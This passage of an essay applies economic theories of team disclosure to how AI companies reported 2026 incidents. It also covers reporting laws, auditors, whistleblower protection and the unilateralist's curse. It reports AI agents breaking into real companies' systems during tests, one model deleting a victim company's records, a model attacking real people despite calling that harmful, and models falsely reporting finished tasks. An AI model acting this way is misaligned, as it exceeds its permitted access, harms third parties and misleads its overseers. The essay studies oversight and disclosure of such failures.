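Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret for longer. But once it told the victims, they could disclose the incidents themselves, so the decision to notify them largely determined whether the public would find out. A company that wants to keep a veto over publication therefore has a reason not to notify the people it has harmed.

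Anthropic did not name the victims in its July account, and it withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims. In September, it added a fourth incident, from January. It also reported that in one of the incidents from the July account, a model had deleted records at a victim's company. In July, Anthropic had mentioned that model's access to the company's data but not the deletion. Anthropic says its first analysis had weaknesses partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

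Meta also said in August that its models had entered real systems during testing. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta's test, like Anthropic's, was connected to the internet by accident. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express.

This sequence resembles unravelling between companies. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents, a rival that stayed silent might have seemed to be hiding something. But other companies also learned what to look for from OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic urged them to carry out similar reviews. Some may have disclosed their incidents when they did because they had just found them.

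### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AISI found its incident through its own security monitoring, when an alert about unusual data transfers on 28 July led staff to an agent that had been targeting real people. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and published a report on 4 August, after notifying GitHub, the software platform where the agent had been active. Someone outside UK AISI already knew part of what had happened, because a software maintainer had refused the agent's malicious code.

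AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses in October that agree on the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task. AISI counts ten because it includes one run by an OpenAI model.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI's investigators also tested other models in simulations and found similar results in those from other companies. Anthropic might have been glad to publish that comparison, but the other companies might have blocked it if they had held a veto.

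The next table compares how long each incident took to reach the public.

| Incident | Who noticed | From noticing to announcement | From first intrusion or attack to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | A few days for Hugging Face, two for OpenAI | 5 days for Hugging Face, 10 for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic | 6 days | Three months or more for the earliest |
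| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic | Less than six weeks | More than seven months |
| AISI's test | AISI | 7 days | 10 days |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure across the incidents was a lack of monitoring. More effort to find the incidents could have shortened the delay by months, whereas a better release rule would have saved days. However, the table includes only disclosed incidents, so it cannot show how often organisations find an incident and do not disclose it.

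### What the law requires

The Record wrote in August that the disclosures had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. Three laws address serious AI incidents, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an authority such as the police |
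| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets more exact deadlines for a first report. A company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

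These laws cover fewer incidents than their names suggest. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, but its lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone and whether a hacking test was designed to elicit such behaviour. Anthropic would have a stronger case for not reporting, because its models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake and the company found no attempt at concealment. SB 53 does not apply to AISI, which tests models but does not develop them.

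The EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a simulated test keeps the exemption if it accidentally reaches the real world. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was for internal use only, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on the market.

An organisation harmed by an incident may have to report it even if the AI company objects. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it.

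### How a duty to report changes the model

In Onuchic and Ramos's theory, a team's decision to disclose a result depends only on which members support disclosure, and the team stays silent if none do. Under a legal duty, the team must disclose the results the duty covers even if every member objects. Its usual decision rule still applies to other results.

The effect on other results can be surprising. Return to the researcher and the developer who each have a veto, with 25 equally likely results worth 1 to 5 to each of them. Without a duty, they publish the nine results worth at least 3 to both. Now suppose the law makes them publish every result worth 1 to the developer. Repeating the earlier calculation gives:

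| | No duty | Duty to publish the developer's 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Results published by agreement | 9 | 6 |
| Results published because of the law | 0 | 5 |
| Results hidden | 16 | 14 |
| Observer's estimate of the researcher after silence | 2.44 | 2.57 |
| Observer's estimate of the developer after silence | 2.44 | 3.07 |

The law brings out five results, but the total disclosed rises by only two. An observer who trusts the team to obey the law knows that a silent developer can no longer be hiding a result worth 1 to the developer, so the observer's estimate of a silent developer rises above 3. The developer then vetoes results worth 3, which they would previously have published.

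Real teams might withdraw fewer results, because the evaluators in Avoyan and Onuchic's card game adjusted their guesses only slightly between rules. If observers did not adjust at all, the duty would add all five results.

The calculation also assumes that the public sees the reports. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. A confidential report lets a regulator act without publicly exposing the developer, but it does not change what the public can infer from the developer's silence.

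Staff still have to decide when an incident counts as discovered. If a 15-day deadline had applied to the misuse of OpenAI's internal systems, a report would have been due around 10 June if the deadline ran from the observation in late May. That was a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. If it ran from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. If it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, the report would have been due on 4 August.

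New York's deadline gives staff even more discretion, because it starts only when the company determines that an incident has occurred. An employee who doubts that an event is serious can delay that determination by asking for more analysis. In the theory, this power to delay is a veto, except that an outsider may later challenge the delay.

Reporting duties also do little to make a company look for incidents. Anthropic had no 15-day deadline between April and July because it did not know about the break-ins. A company that searches harder finds more that it must report, which is one reason duties to disclose can discourage testing. The EU Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to track and document serious incidents as well as report them, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents. Neither law sets how many old transcripts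 a company must check.

### Outside auditors

One way to increase the effort put into finding problems is to give the job to someone who gains from finding them. In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

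Hiring an auditor does not settle who may publish the auditor's findings. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The terms changed in October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

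METR now has a nearly unilateral right to publish its conclusions, though not all of the evidence. The theory predicts that this right gives its investigators a stronger reason to search and exposes them to more blame. If METR reports nothing alarming and a serious fault is found later, outsiders will find it harder to excuse METR than they would have when Anthropic had a veto.

Members of an internal safety team depend on the company for their jobs. If managers must approve what they publish, the team adds people to look for problems, but managers can still block publication. Even then, the team may prevent harm by getting warnings to the right people, which did not happen at OpenAI in May and June.

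### Do joint investigations favour consensus?

According to the theory, a consensus rule is better when effort mainly helps colleagues or makes everyone's results agree more closely. Joint investigations involve several kinds of work, only some of which meet either condition.

Tracing an intrusion helps both organisations involved. Hugging Face's evidence helped OpenAI confirm what its agents had done, and OpenAI's evidence helped Hugging Face learn who had attacked it. But mutual benefit is not enough to justify a consensus rule, as the example of Maya and Tom showed. If two organisations gain about equally from each other's work, each should keep the right to publish without the other's agreement.

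Repairs fit the condition better. OpenAI told the maker of the software service about weaknesses that OpenAI's agents had exploited, so that the maker could fix them. Much of the benefit went to the maker and its other customers. An agreement to wait for a repair before publishing could reward this kind of help without giving anyone a permanent veto over publication.

A consensus rule is least suited to deciding who was at fault, because one side would have a reason to block almost any clear answer. In September, for example, when Anthropic put more of the blame on its models, the evidence favoured the people who had built the tests over those who had trained the models.

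Separate accounts, like those of AISI and Anthropic, avoid this problem. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research likewise published an independent report on OpenAI's models on the same day that OpenAI published its own. Investigators who write separately can still share evidence. Each has a reason to find what the other might prefer to leave out, and readers can compare the reports.

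### Blameless post-mortems

Blameless post-mortems, which are meant to find causes rather than someone to blame, are another way to get people to talk about failures. John Allspaw, then an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in 2012 that engineers who expect punishment will not give the details others need to prevent the next failure.

Anthropic's July account appeals to this culture. It says the company is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but it names no employee who made a mistake. OpenAI's technical report likewise refers to "on-call response staff" without naming them.

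Onuchic and Ramos link published post-mortems to the consensus rule, under which anyone involved can veto disclosure. But a post-mortem protects people differently from a veto because it discloses the failure while obscuring who caused it, so it can reduce both blame and secrecy.

The example of Maya and Tom gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Under the consensus rule, a member with a bad result gets 0 if the team publishes and 0.375 if it stays silent. Now suppose that outsiders can connect a published result to the person responsible only 30% of the time, and otherwise assume the average, 0.6. A bad result is then worth

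0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

This is more than 0.375, so if the observer's estimate after silence stayed the same, nobody would use the veto and the team would publish everything. But a good result is now worth only 0.72 instead of 1, so a member who works to raise their own chance of success by 0.2 gains 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.42) = 0.06. They would gain slightly more, 0.075, under an ordinary consensus rule, and much more, 0.20, if the team published everything with names attached.

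Blameless publication may therefore release far more information than a veto, while reducing researchers' effort to find problems only slightly more. It works less well when the person at fault is easy to identify. If only one team could have trained a model, leaving out the team members' names does not protect them much.

A company can recover some of the lost incentive by assigning responsibility for decisions in advance, without punishing honest mistakes. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert in the June test had received the highest rating, the on-call staff who let the test continue would have needed evidence under this rule that it was safe.

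OpenAI's plan covers who decides to notify affected parties. Anthropic has promised clear criteria for what it will publish about its models' behaviour and when. Such criteria are most useful if a company sets them before the next incident, when nobody knows whose work it will embarrass.

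## Where real organisations depart from the model

The theory of team disclosure leaves out much of what happens inside an AI company. It assumes that outsiders know the decision rule and know that a result exists. It also assumes that a team of equals chooses once between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and that publishing can hurt a member only through what the result reveals. The numerical examples below relax these assumptions and are new calculations, not results from the papers.

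### When there may be nothing to report

Company managers are often reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained this partly by investors' doubt about whether the managers have a forecast.

Kartik and colleagues write the observer's estimate after silence in such a model as a weighted average:

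estimate after silence = w × (average of all results) + (1 − w) × (average of hidden results),

where w is the probability that a silent person has no evidence. The less likely it is that evidence exists, the less the observer blames anyone for silence.

A search for faults may end without usable evidence, and outsiders seldom know that it took place. Suppose Maya and Tom get a publishable result only 30% of the time, and each half of it is good with probability 0.6, as before. Under the unilateral rule, they are silent if they have no result (70%) or if both halves are bad (0.30 × 0.16 = 4.8%). The observer's estimate of Maya after silence is then

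(0.70 × 0.6 + 0.048 × 0) ÷ 0.748 = 0.56.

Under the consensus rule, they are also silent when only one half is good, and the estimate is

(0.70 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.24) ÷ 0.892 = 0.55.

| Chance that a result exists | Estimate after silence, unilateral rule | Estimate after silence, consensus rule | Incentive for self-improving effort, unilateral rule | Incentive for self-improving effort, consensus rule |
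|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.097 | 0.037 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.047 | 0.016 |

At 30%, there is almost no difference in blame between the rules. The unilateral rule still gives Maya about three times the incentive to improve her own half, mainly because it leads to more good work being published. When the two researchers have a result, they publish it 84% of the time under the unilateral rule and 36% under the consensus rule.

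The consensus rule still gives Maya more reason to help Tom. Helping him is worth 0.016 to her under the consensus rule and −0.013 under the unilateral rule. If Tom can publish alone, improving his half makes him more likely to expose a bad half of hers. She would rather keep a bad half unpublished, so that it looks like one of the many occasions when there is nothing to report.

Doubt about whether results exist therefore weakens researchers' incentive under both rules but doesn't change which rule gives the stronger one. If effort instead determines whether any evidence exists, as in the earlier trial of the detection method, a researcher who decides alone has the strongest incentive. A company could remove much of the doubt by announcing each search when it begins.

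### When outsiders do not know the rule

Most AI companies do not publish their rules for releasing research, so outsiders have to guess who could have broken a silence.

Suppose a result always exists, but the observer thinks the unilateral and consensus rules are equally likely. Maya and Tom are silent 16% of the time under the unilateral rule and 64% under the consensus rule, so an observer who sees silence becomes 80% confident that the team uses the consensus rule. The observer's estimate of Maya is then 0.30, whichever rule the team actually uses.

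When an observer does not know which rule applies, the result is unfair to researchers under a veto. Maya's expected reputation is then 0.55 if Tom can block her and 0.65 if he cannot, compared with 0.6 under either rule when the observer knows which one applies. Researchers under a veto therefore have a reason to tell outsiders about it. If they all did, outsiders could infer that anyone who did not mention a veto was free to publish. However, confidentiality terms can prevent researchers from disclosing a veto.

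Not knowing the rule narrows the gap in incentives a little. The value to Maya of self-improving effort falls from 0.20 to 0.18 under the unilateral rule and rises from 0.075 to 0.084 under the consensus rule.

Outsiders can learn a team's rule from its record, but only if they know how often it had something to publish. For an outsider who starts with even odds, three silences in a row make the team 64 times as likely to have vetoes as not if it always had a result, but only 1.7 times as likely if it had one 30% of the time.

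People within a company may disagree about the rule. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job.

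*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a critical commentary by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), adds that Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

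Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. But colleagues who are unsure what they may share have a reason to ask permission for everything, which moves a team towards the consensus rule whatever its written policy. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

### The price of using a right to publish

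In Onuchic and Ramos's model, a team member can publish over a colleague's objection without penalty. An employee who does this at a real company may lose their salary or company shares, or be sued and lose. A right to publish unilaterally is not equivalent to the model's unilateral rule if using it gets the employee fired.

In the earlier example, the researcher's red-teaming lowers the developer's chance of a good result from 0.8 to 0.6. Suppose either can publish alone, but whoever publishes over the other's objection loses L, on a scale where a good published result is worth 1.

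| Price of publishing over an objection (L) | Researcher's incentive to search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 or 0.025 |
| More than 1 | 0.025 |

If a researcher loses more than 1 by publishing alone, nobody uses the right to do so, and the incentive is the same as under the consensus rule. If the loss is between 0.625 and 1, the outcome depends on what outsiders expect. Suppose, for example, that the loss is 0.75. If outsiders expect researchers to publish alone, they assume the worst about a silent researcher, who then gains 1 by publishing and so accepts the loss. If they expect researchers to give in, they estimate a silent researcher at 0.375, and publishing gains only 0.625, which is less than the loss.

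Retaliation also gives researchers under the unilateral rule a reason to help each other, as a veto does. Maya gains nothing by helping Tom improve his half when there is no retaliation, but she gains 0.06 when retaliation carries a penalty of 0.5, because her help makes Tom less likely to object to publication.

Outsiders usually do not know how much a particular person would lose by publishing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this by giving each holder of evidence a private cost of disclosing it. Dye's model is the special case in which the cost is either zero or infinite, since a person with an infinite cost never discloses and so looks the same to outsiders as a person with no evidence.

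For example, suppose researchers each work alone and have results worth 1 to 5. Half can publish freely, and the other half would lose 3 by publishing. The observer's estimate after silence is then 2.57. Researchers in the second group hide even a 5, because publishing it would leave them with only 2. Their fear of publishing makes silence safer for the first group, who now hide a 2. If everyone could publish freely, every result above 1 would come out.

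Hiding evidence can also bring penalties. Kartik and colleagues cite the case of Honda, which an American regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of claims of death and injury. In their theory only the net cost matters, so a penalty for concealment can offset the cost of disclosure. But the company pays this kind of fine, which gives managers a reason to approve publication and does less for a researcher whose managers still refuse.

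A researcher's concern for the public offsets part of the price they face. Someone who values informing the public at 0.3 and faces a price of 0.5 behaves like someone who cares only about reputation and faces a price of 0.2. Such people make the unilateral rule more effective, but under the consensus rule their concern cannot override anyone else's veto.

### Contracts and whistleblower law

Some researchers have taken large personal risks to stay free to speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind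 published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

A similar dispute arose at Google DeepMind in November 2026. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays a Washington Post report, says that staff had petitioned managers to remove a contract clause banning them from criticising the company, even after they leave. Google said it did not plan to enforce the ban on former employees, and it had begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed existing ones.

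A ban that a company never enforces can still keep people quiet. If a researcher with $2 million at stake thinks there is a 5% chance of losing it for speaking out, the expected loss is $100,000. Deleting the ban from the contract removes that loss, while a promise not to enforce it reduces the loss only as far as the researcher believes the promise.

American law protects these employees unevenly. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Private employees are usually protected only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct, so they may not protect someone who reports a dangerous AI model when no one has broken a law.

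California's SB 53 protects some warnings about AI, but Sayidali and colleagues say the risk must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Logs of a model that falsely reports finishing its tasks would probably fall well below that threshold. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

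The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors. But on 1 October, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress.

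Even a good whistleblower law would not fully create the unilateral rule. An employee who confidentially reports a danger to a government body may prompt it to act, but gets no credit from other researchers or future employers, because they never see the evidence. Such protection therefore does more for someone motivated by public safety than for someone building a career.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. When a company can plausibly give another reason for a dismissal, a legal ban on retaliation reduces the risk researchers take by publishing but doesn't remove it.

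In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A credible promise would bring a unilateral right closer to the version in the theory. It would be most credible if OpenAI specified in advance which information employees may share and with whom, since OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about this.

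### Late and partial disclosure

A company can delay publishing a result, leave parts out or describe a fault in milder terms, rather than publishing the whole result at once or concealing it for good.

A veto holder may agree to release a finding after a delay. In the model of *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), the facts the observer cares about change over time, so old evidence is less informative about the present. When evidence carries a date, its holder releases bad news once it is too old to lower the observer's current opinion.

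Suppose the developer has a 20% chance of repairing a fault each month. A fault found in five-month-old logs then has a 33% chance of still being there, and one found in six-month-old logs has a 26% chance. If outsiders who have heard nothing put the chance of such a fault at 30%, the developer will agree to publish after six months but not after five.

With dated evidence, a veto may only delay the release of a finding. This makes the consensus rule less harmful for findings that keep their value, such as a new method of testing. A delayed release does not help users who needed to know about a fault while they were relying on the model, so the unilateral rule is better for them.

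Delay can reveal information about a finding if outsiders know that the finding exists. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (Buhai, 2025) studies a sealed file whose existence, current holder and review dates are public, much like a case in a company's compliance department. At each review, the holder can keep the file, pass it on or release it. If the holder keeps it, outsiders can infer that its contents are not the kind the holder would have passed on or released.

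For example, suppose a public register lists a file on a fault whose severity is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, and a manager would release the file at the first review only if the severity were 1 or 2. If the manager keeps the file, outsiders can infer that the severity is at least 3. Without the register, and with only a 30% chance that a file exists, outsiders who saw no release would put the chance of a hidden fault that severe at about 20%. A public register therefore puts pressure on whoever holds a finding, even under a consensus rule.

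AI companies have no public register of this kind, and outsiders often learn of a delay only when it ends. Koch says OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about at least one incident in which its agents had attacked an outside system, until external investigators found it. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

When a result has separable parts, leaving some out can reduce conflict. If Maya and Tom could publish their halves separately, each would decide about their own half, as under the leader rule. Each would publish their half if it was good, and outsiders would assume a missing half was bad. Work that improves one's own half would be worth the full 0.20, but neither would gain by helping the other.

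The researcher and the developer cannot divide the logs of the deceptive model in this way, because the lines that make the researcher look good also make the developer look bad. If both must approve the text, the developer can insist on removing the most damaging lines. In the theory, the observer would notice the gap and suspect the developer, but real readers may not know that anything is missing.

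The House Democrats complained about such an omission. According to Constantin, their letter says that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. OpenAI's reply of 31 August to an earlier letter did not mention the warnings. Partial disclosure strengthens the case for a unilateral right, because under such a right anyone who knows what an official account leaves out can publish it, and the people writing the account know this.

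### Managers, future projects and departures

Managers can veto a paper, and they also decide who gets a raise or an interesting project. They can therefore grant researchers a right and still penalise them for using it. If a manager can penalise publication heavily enough to deter it, a written unilateral rule works like a leader rule with the manager in charge.

Managers can also stop a warning from going further inside the company. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, says the executives who heard the warnings about monitoring replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

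Buhai's model suggests sending the same record to two holders, such as a manager and an outside evaluator. If one withholds it, that changes what outsiders believe before the other acts. But this too requires outsiders to know that both holders have it.

Colleagues who will work with a researcher again can deter them from publishing without a manager's help. Suppose that publishing over the developer's objection makes each later joint project worth 0.1 less to the researcher, perhaps because the developer stops explaining how new models work. With four projects to come, the researcher loses 0.4 by publishing and still does it, but with twelve the loss is 1.2, and the researcher won't use the right to publish. A unilateral right is therefore worth more to an outside evaluator on a single assignment than to an employee who expects to stay for years.

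An employee can also leave. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was quitting the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought their safety work was inadequate in the face of the competitive pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake.

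Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterwards. He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

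Robinson's complaint is about effort as much as disclosure. Onuchic and Ramos treat culture as part of the decision rule, but a rushed schedule also makes careful work harder for researchers. In the red-teaming example, searching is worth at most 0.20 to the researcher. If launch deadlines raise the personal burden of a search above 0.20, a researcher who cares only about reputation will not search under either rule.

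People who leave a company are freer to give their opinions, but they gain no right to publish its evidence. Coxon and Robinson offered informed judgements, whereas the theory concerns logs and test results that outsiders can check. Former employees who are still bound by confidentiality cannot release these, so their departures are a poor substitute for a unilateral right. Departures may also weaken that right for the teams left behind, because the people most willing to give up a job over safety are also the most likely to have used it.

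## Hazardous findings and rules between the two extremes

The main objection to letting any one person publish is that some safety findings help attackers. A prompt that gets every major chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent is evidence of a fault that others can check, but anyone who reads the prompt can also use it. The unilateral rule gives researchers a strong reason to look for such faults, but it also lets the least worried member of the team decide whether a finding is safe to publish.

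### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. They all want what is best for the public, but the discovery gets out if even one of them underestimates the risk.

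If each of N people independently has a probability p of judging a harmful finding safe, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five people and p = 10%, the team releases the harmful finding 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time, even though each person is right 90% of the time.

A veto has the opposite problem. If each of the five has a 10% chance of judging a harmless finding dangerous, the consensus rule blocks it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse with the sign reversed. Rules that require several supporters do much better on both counts:

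| Rule for a team of five | Harmful findings released | Harmless findings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 41% | Almost none |
| Two supporters | 8% | 0.05% |
| Majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Leader | 10% | 10% |
| Consensus | Almost none | 41% |

The choice between the extremes depends on how common harmful findings are and how much damage they do. Suppose five findings in a hundred are harmful. On average, the unilateral rule releases two of those five, and the consensus rule blocks 39 of the 95 harmless ones. The consensus rule is then better only if releasing a harmful finding does more than 19 times as much damage as withholding a harmless one. A ratio that high is plausible for a nerve agent recipe but not for most chatbot faults.

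The majority rule works well only if people make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same risk assessment, and it is wrong 10% of the time, the group will be wrong 10% of the time under any rule.

Hazardous findings also require people to vote on the danger to the public, whereas the members in Onuchic and Ramos's theory vote on the effect on their own reputations. A researcher who expects credit may too readily judge a finding safe. If that researcher misjudges a harmful finding as safe 30% of the time, and each of the other four people does so 10% of the time, the unilateral rule releases 54% of harmful findings. Embarrassment can also distort a majority vote. If two of the five always oppose publication because they built the model, the other three must all vote to publish. If each of the three misjudges a harmless finding as dangerous 10% of the time, the team blocks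 27% of harmless findings.

For the same reason, a developer's veto is a poor safeguard against hazardous findings. The developer will block logs that are embarrassing but useless to attackers, and may approve a dangerous paper about another developer's product.

### Remedies and replies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become more reluctant to do so, enough that the group's bias disappears. They describe three ways to follow it.

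The simplest remedy is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But this takes time, people may still disagree afterwards, and sharing a hazardous finding with more people can itself be dangerous.

They can also correct for the curse through their own reasoning. A decision to publish changes the outcome only if nobody else would have published, so each person should ask how safe the finding is likely to be if all the others think it harmful. In the example with five people, if harmful and harmless findings are equally common, the odds are 729 to 1 that a lone supporter is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious people should be when the true values of initiatives vary around zero and everyone's estimates are equally noisy. A person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, each should require an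 estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, one standard deviation.

Finally, people can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, for example by holding a majority vote or following existing institutions. Even a leader rule with an arbitrary leader, such as the tallest person, would remove the bias, although it would not correct that person's errors.

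Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already manage the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

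*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more hostile to a norm of conformity, arguing that it would slow progress further because societies already punish dissent and reward deference. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote on whether to publish could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured publication. They also accept that the curse may have done some good by offsetting an excess of deference.

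Both replies are plausible at AI companies, but for different findings. Researchers who want to publish embarrassing logs already face dismissal and lawsuits, which give them enough reason to hesitate. A method for defeating safeguards is closer to Armstrong's cases, since nobody can withdraw it once attackers have it. A company could therefore let individual researchers publish embarrassing findings without agreement from others, but still require agreement on hazardous ones. The rules below are meant to separate the two kinds of findings in different ways. Onuchic and Ramos found that a rule between the extremes can also be the best for effort.

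### A veto that expires

Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately so that the company can fix it before attackers learn of it, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In its traditional form, the company also decides when the researcher may publish, which amounts to an unlimited veto.

Members of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, worked this way for over a decade before they adopted deadlines. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team then began giving companies 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the flaw even if they hadn't fixed it. In the theory's terms, the chance of disclosure when only the finder favours it is 0 until the deadline and 1 afterwards.

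By July 2025, companies had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws on Project Zero's list before the team published them. One company responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures support the earlier argument that developers repair faults sooner when they expect exposure, but they do not come from a controlled comparison. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

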